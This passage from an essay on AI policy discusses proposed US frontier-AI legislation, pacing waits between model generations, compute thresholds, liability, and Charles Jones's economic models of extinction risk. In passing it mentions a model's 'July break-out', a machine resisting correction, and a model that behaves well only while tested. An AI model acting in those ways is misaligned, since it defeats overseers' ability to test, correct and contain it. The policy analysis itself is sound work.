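In the summer of 2026 the American government was holding back AI models without anything like Posner's review board. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Officials worked with few published rules.

That September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that protection against the risks could keep up. A few days earlier, the lawmakers behind three new state laws on AI safety had gone further. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, so they did not think their own laws would be enough.

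Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, contains an outline for legislation. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, because its benefits were great, and because he believed that people could build it safely. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, summarises the main provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model when they began to train it or use it internally, not only when they sold it.
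- Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine models for dangers such as loss of control, and the government could block a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, as bank examiners do.
- An agency would stop models that passed certain thresholds of ability without safeguards to match.

This is recognisably Posner's board, with some of its gaps filled. It would cover private companies whether or not they took federal money. It would replace Posner's test of "undue risk" with tests for particular abilities, which engineers can carry out. It would also cover machines that a company never sells, such as the model behind the July break-out, which OpenAI described as a research prototype. Posner distrusted Brookhaven's assessors because the laboratory had chosen them, and using licensed testers would partly address that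 concern.

Bank supervision is a worrying model, however. In 2023 American supervisors knew of weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank, but the bank still failed, and the government then protected the depositors. Acting too late can be tolerable in banking because somebody can usually repair the damage. If a machine resisted correction, acting late might be no better than not acting at all.

To address that problem, Amodei's fifth provision would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh puts the wait at 60 to 90 days in the proposed law and 14 days in the version Anthropic adopted for itself. It comes at the same stage as the hospital machine's fourth year, when the ministry lets the machine rewrite its own software.

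The effect of the wait depends on how fast AI research is going. If a company needs a year to produce a new model, another 60 days makes little difference. If machines could design and train a successor in a week, a 60-day wait would limit them to between five and six generations a year. A 90-day wait would allow fewer than four, and Anthropic's 14 days about 17. The rule would therefore slow research most during an intelligence explosion, when people would most need it. But a company could still make large gains within one generation, and the wait is useful only if testers can find a bad goal in the time they have. A machine that behaves well during testing would pass whether the wait was 14 days or 90.

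OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day. By Parekh's account, they disclosed that the company had paused training of its most capable models in September, and they called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would raise the limits only as safeguards proved effective, and government would have no part in enforcing them. Joy made a similar proposal in 2003, when he wanted scientific communities to police themselves. Both proposals have the same weakness, because parties that agree on a limit have good reason to suspect one another of exceeding it.

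Amodei's plan met a "chilly reception" outside his company (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, had objected in October to a bill that Anthropic had drafted. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because it treated all models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

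He had a point about the number. One chip that does a million billion operations a second would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 of them, but 10,000 such chips would need only 12 days. As chips improve, more companies will be able to afford this, and a start-up may exceed the threshold with a model that is by then far from the most advanced. Hibbard's threshold went out of date in the same way. This is a reason to change the rule rather than abandon it. Congress could let an agency raise the number, and thresholds based on ability should stay useful for longer.

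Sacks's preferred alternative was product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability could work well for incidents like the July break-out, where the victims are identifiable companies and a court can put a price on the damage. It fails for the largest dangers because, as Joy wrote in 2000, no company could pay for them. Amodei wanted both liability and regulation, and thought that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

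In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that critics had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it sought rules to protect itself from competitors. This charge is harder to judge. Anthropic could well gain from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but a power to block training runs would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. Posner's question about Brookhaven, who chooses the assessors, matters here too, because the charge would be fair if a law let the large companies select their own evaluators.

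### Charles Jones on growth and extinction

Posner never applied his method to AI, but Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, did so twenty years later in two papers on different questions.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how long a society should go on using a technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Society chooses when to stop, after which both the growth and the danger end. It should continue as long as

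value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ annual risk.

The right-hand side is 10 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 10. Jones puts the left-hand side at about 6 for the United States today, meaning that people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in it. Society should therefore start using AI. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left-hand side rises. Society should stop using AI when it reaches 10.

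How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should continue for 40 years. People would then be 55 times as rich, but there would have been a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If the benefit declines somewhat faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be about 57 per cent richer and the accumulated risk of extinction would be 4 per cent. At an annual risk of 2 per cent, the right-hand side falls to 5, and society should never start.

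So a modest change in one assumption about human preferences turns a 40-year gamble into a very short one. This supports Posner's hunch that in rich countries, more wealth was unlikely to justify a greater risk of catastrophe. Jones found an important exception. People should accept considerably more danger if AI also lengthens their lives, because the risk and the benefit are then both measured in years of life, and growing richer does not make extra years less valuable. Friedman had put a similar argument about near-gods to Posner, who dismissed it rather quickly.

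The model takes the risk as given. Amodei objects to this assumption in his November essay, where he writes that the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. Jones's second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), allows for that by letting society pay to reduce the risk.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million, from which Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than the United States produces per head in a year. Spread over twenty years, that is more than 5 per cent of national income annually. Jones compares this with the covid pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent and gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output.

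At Posner's $50,000 a life, avoiding the same 1 per cent risk would be worth only $500 a person, but he meant that figure for chances like one in 10 million. His reason for using it no longer applies at 1 per cent, and his usual figure of $7 million gives an answer close to Jones's. Posner and Jones differ much less about the value of life than about how likely the disaster is.

Parson had pointed out, about Posner's asteroids, that the amount people are willing to pay is not necessarily the amount they should spend. Jones's model therefore accounts for how effective the spending would be. Under most of the assumptions he considered, he still found that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year was justified, even if people cared nothing about future generations. In the United States that would be about $300 billion a year, or 30,000 times the $10 million research programme imagined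 earlier. Nobody has good evidence of how much safety such a sum would buy, and a field with so few trained researchers probably could not spend it well at first.
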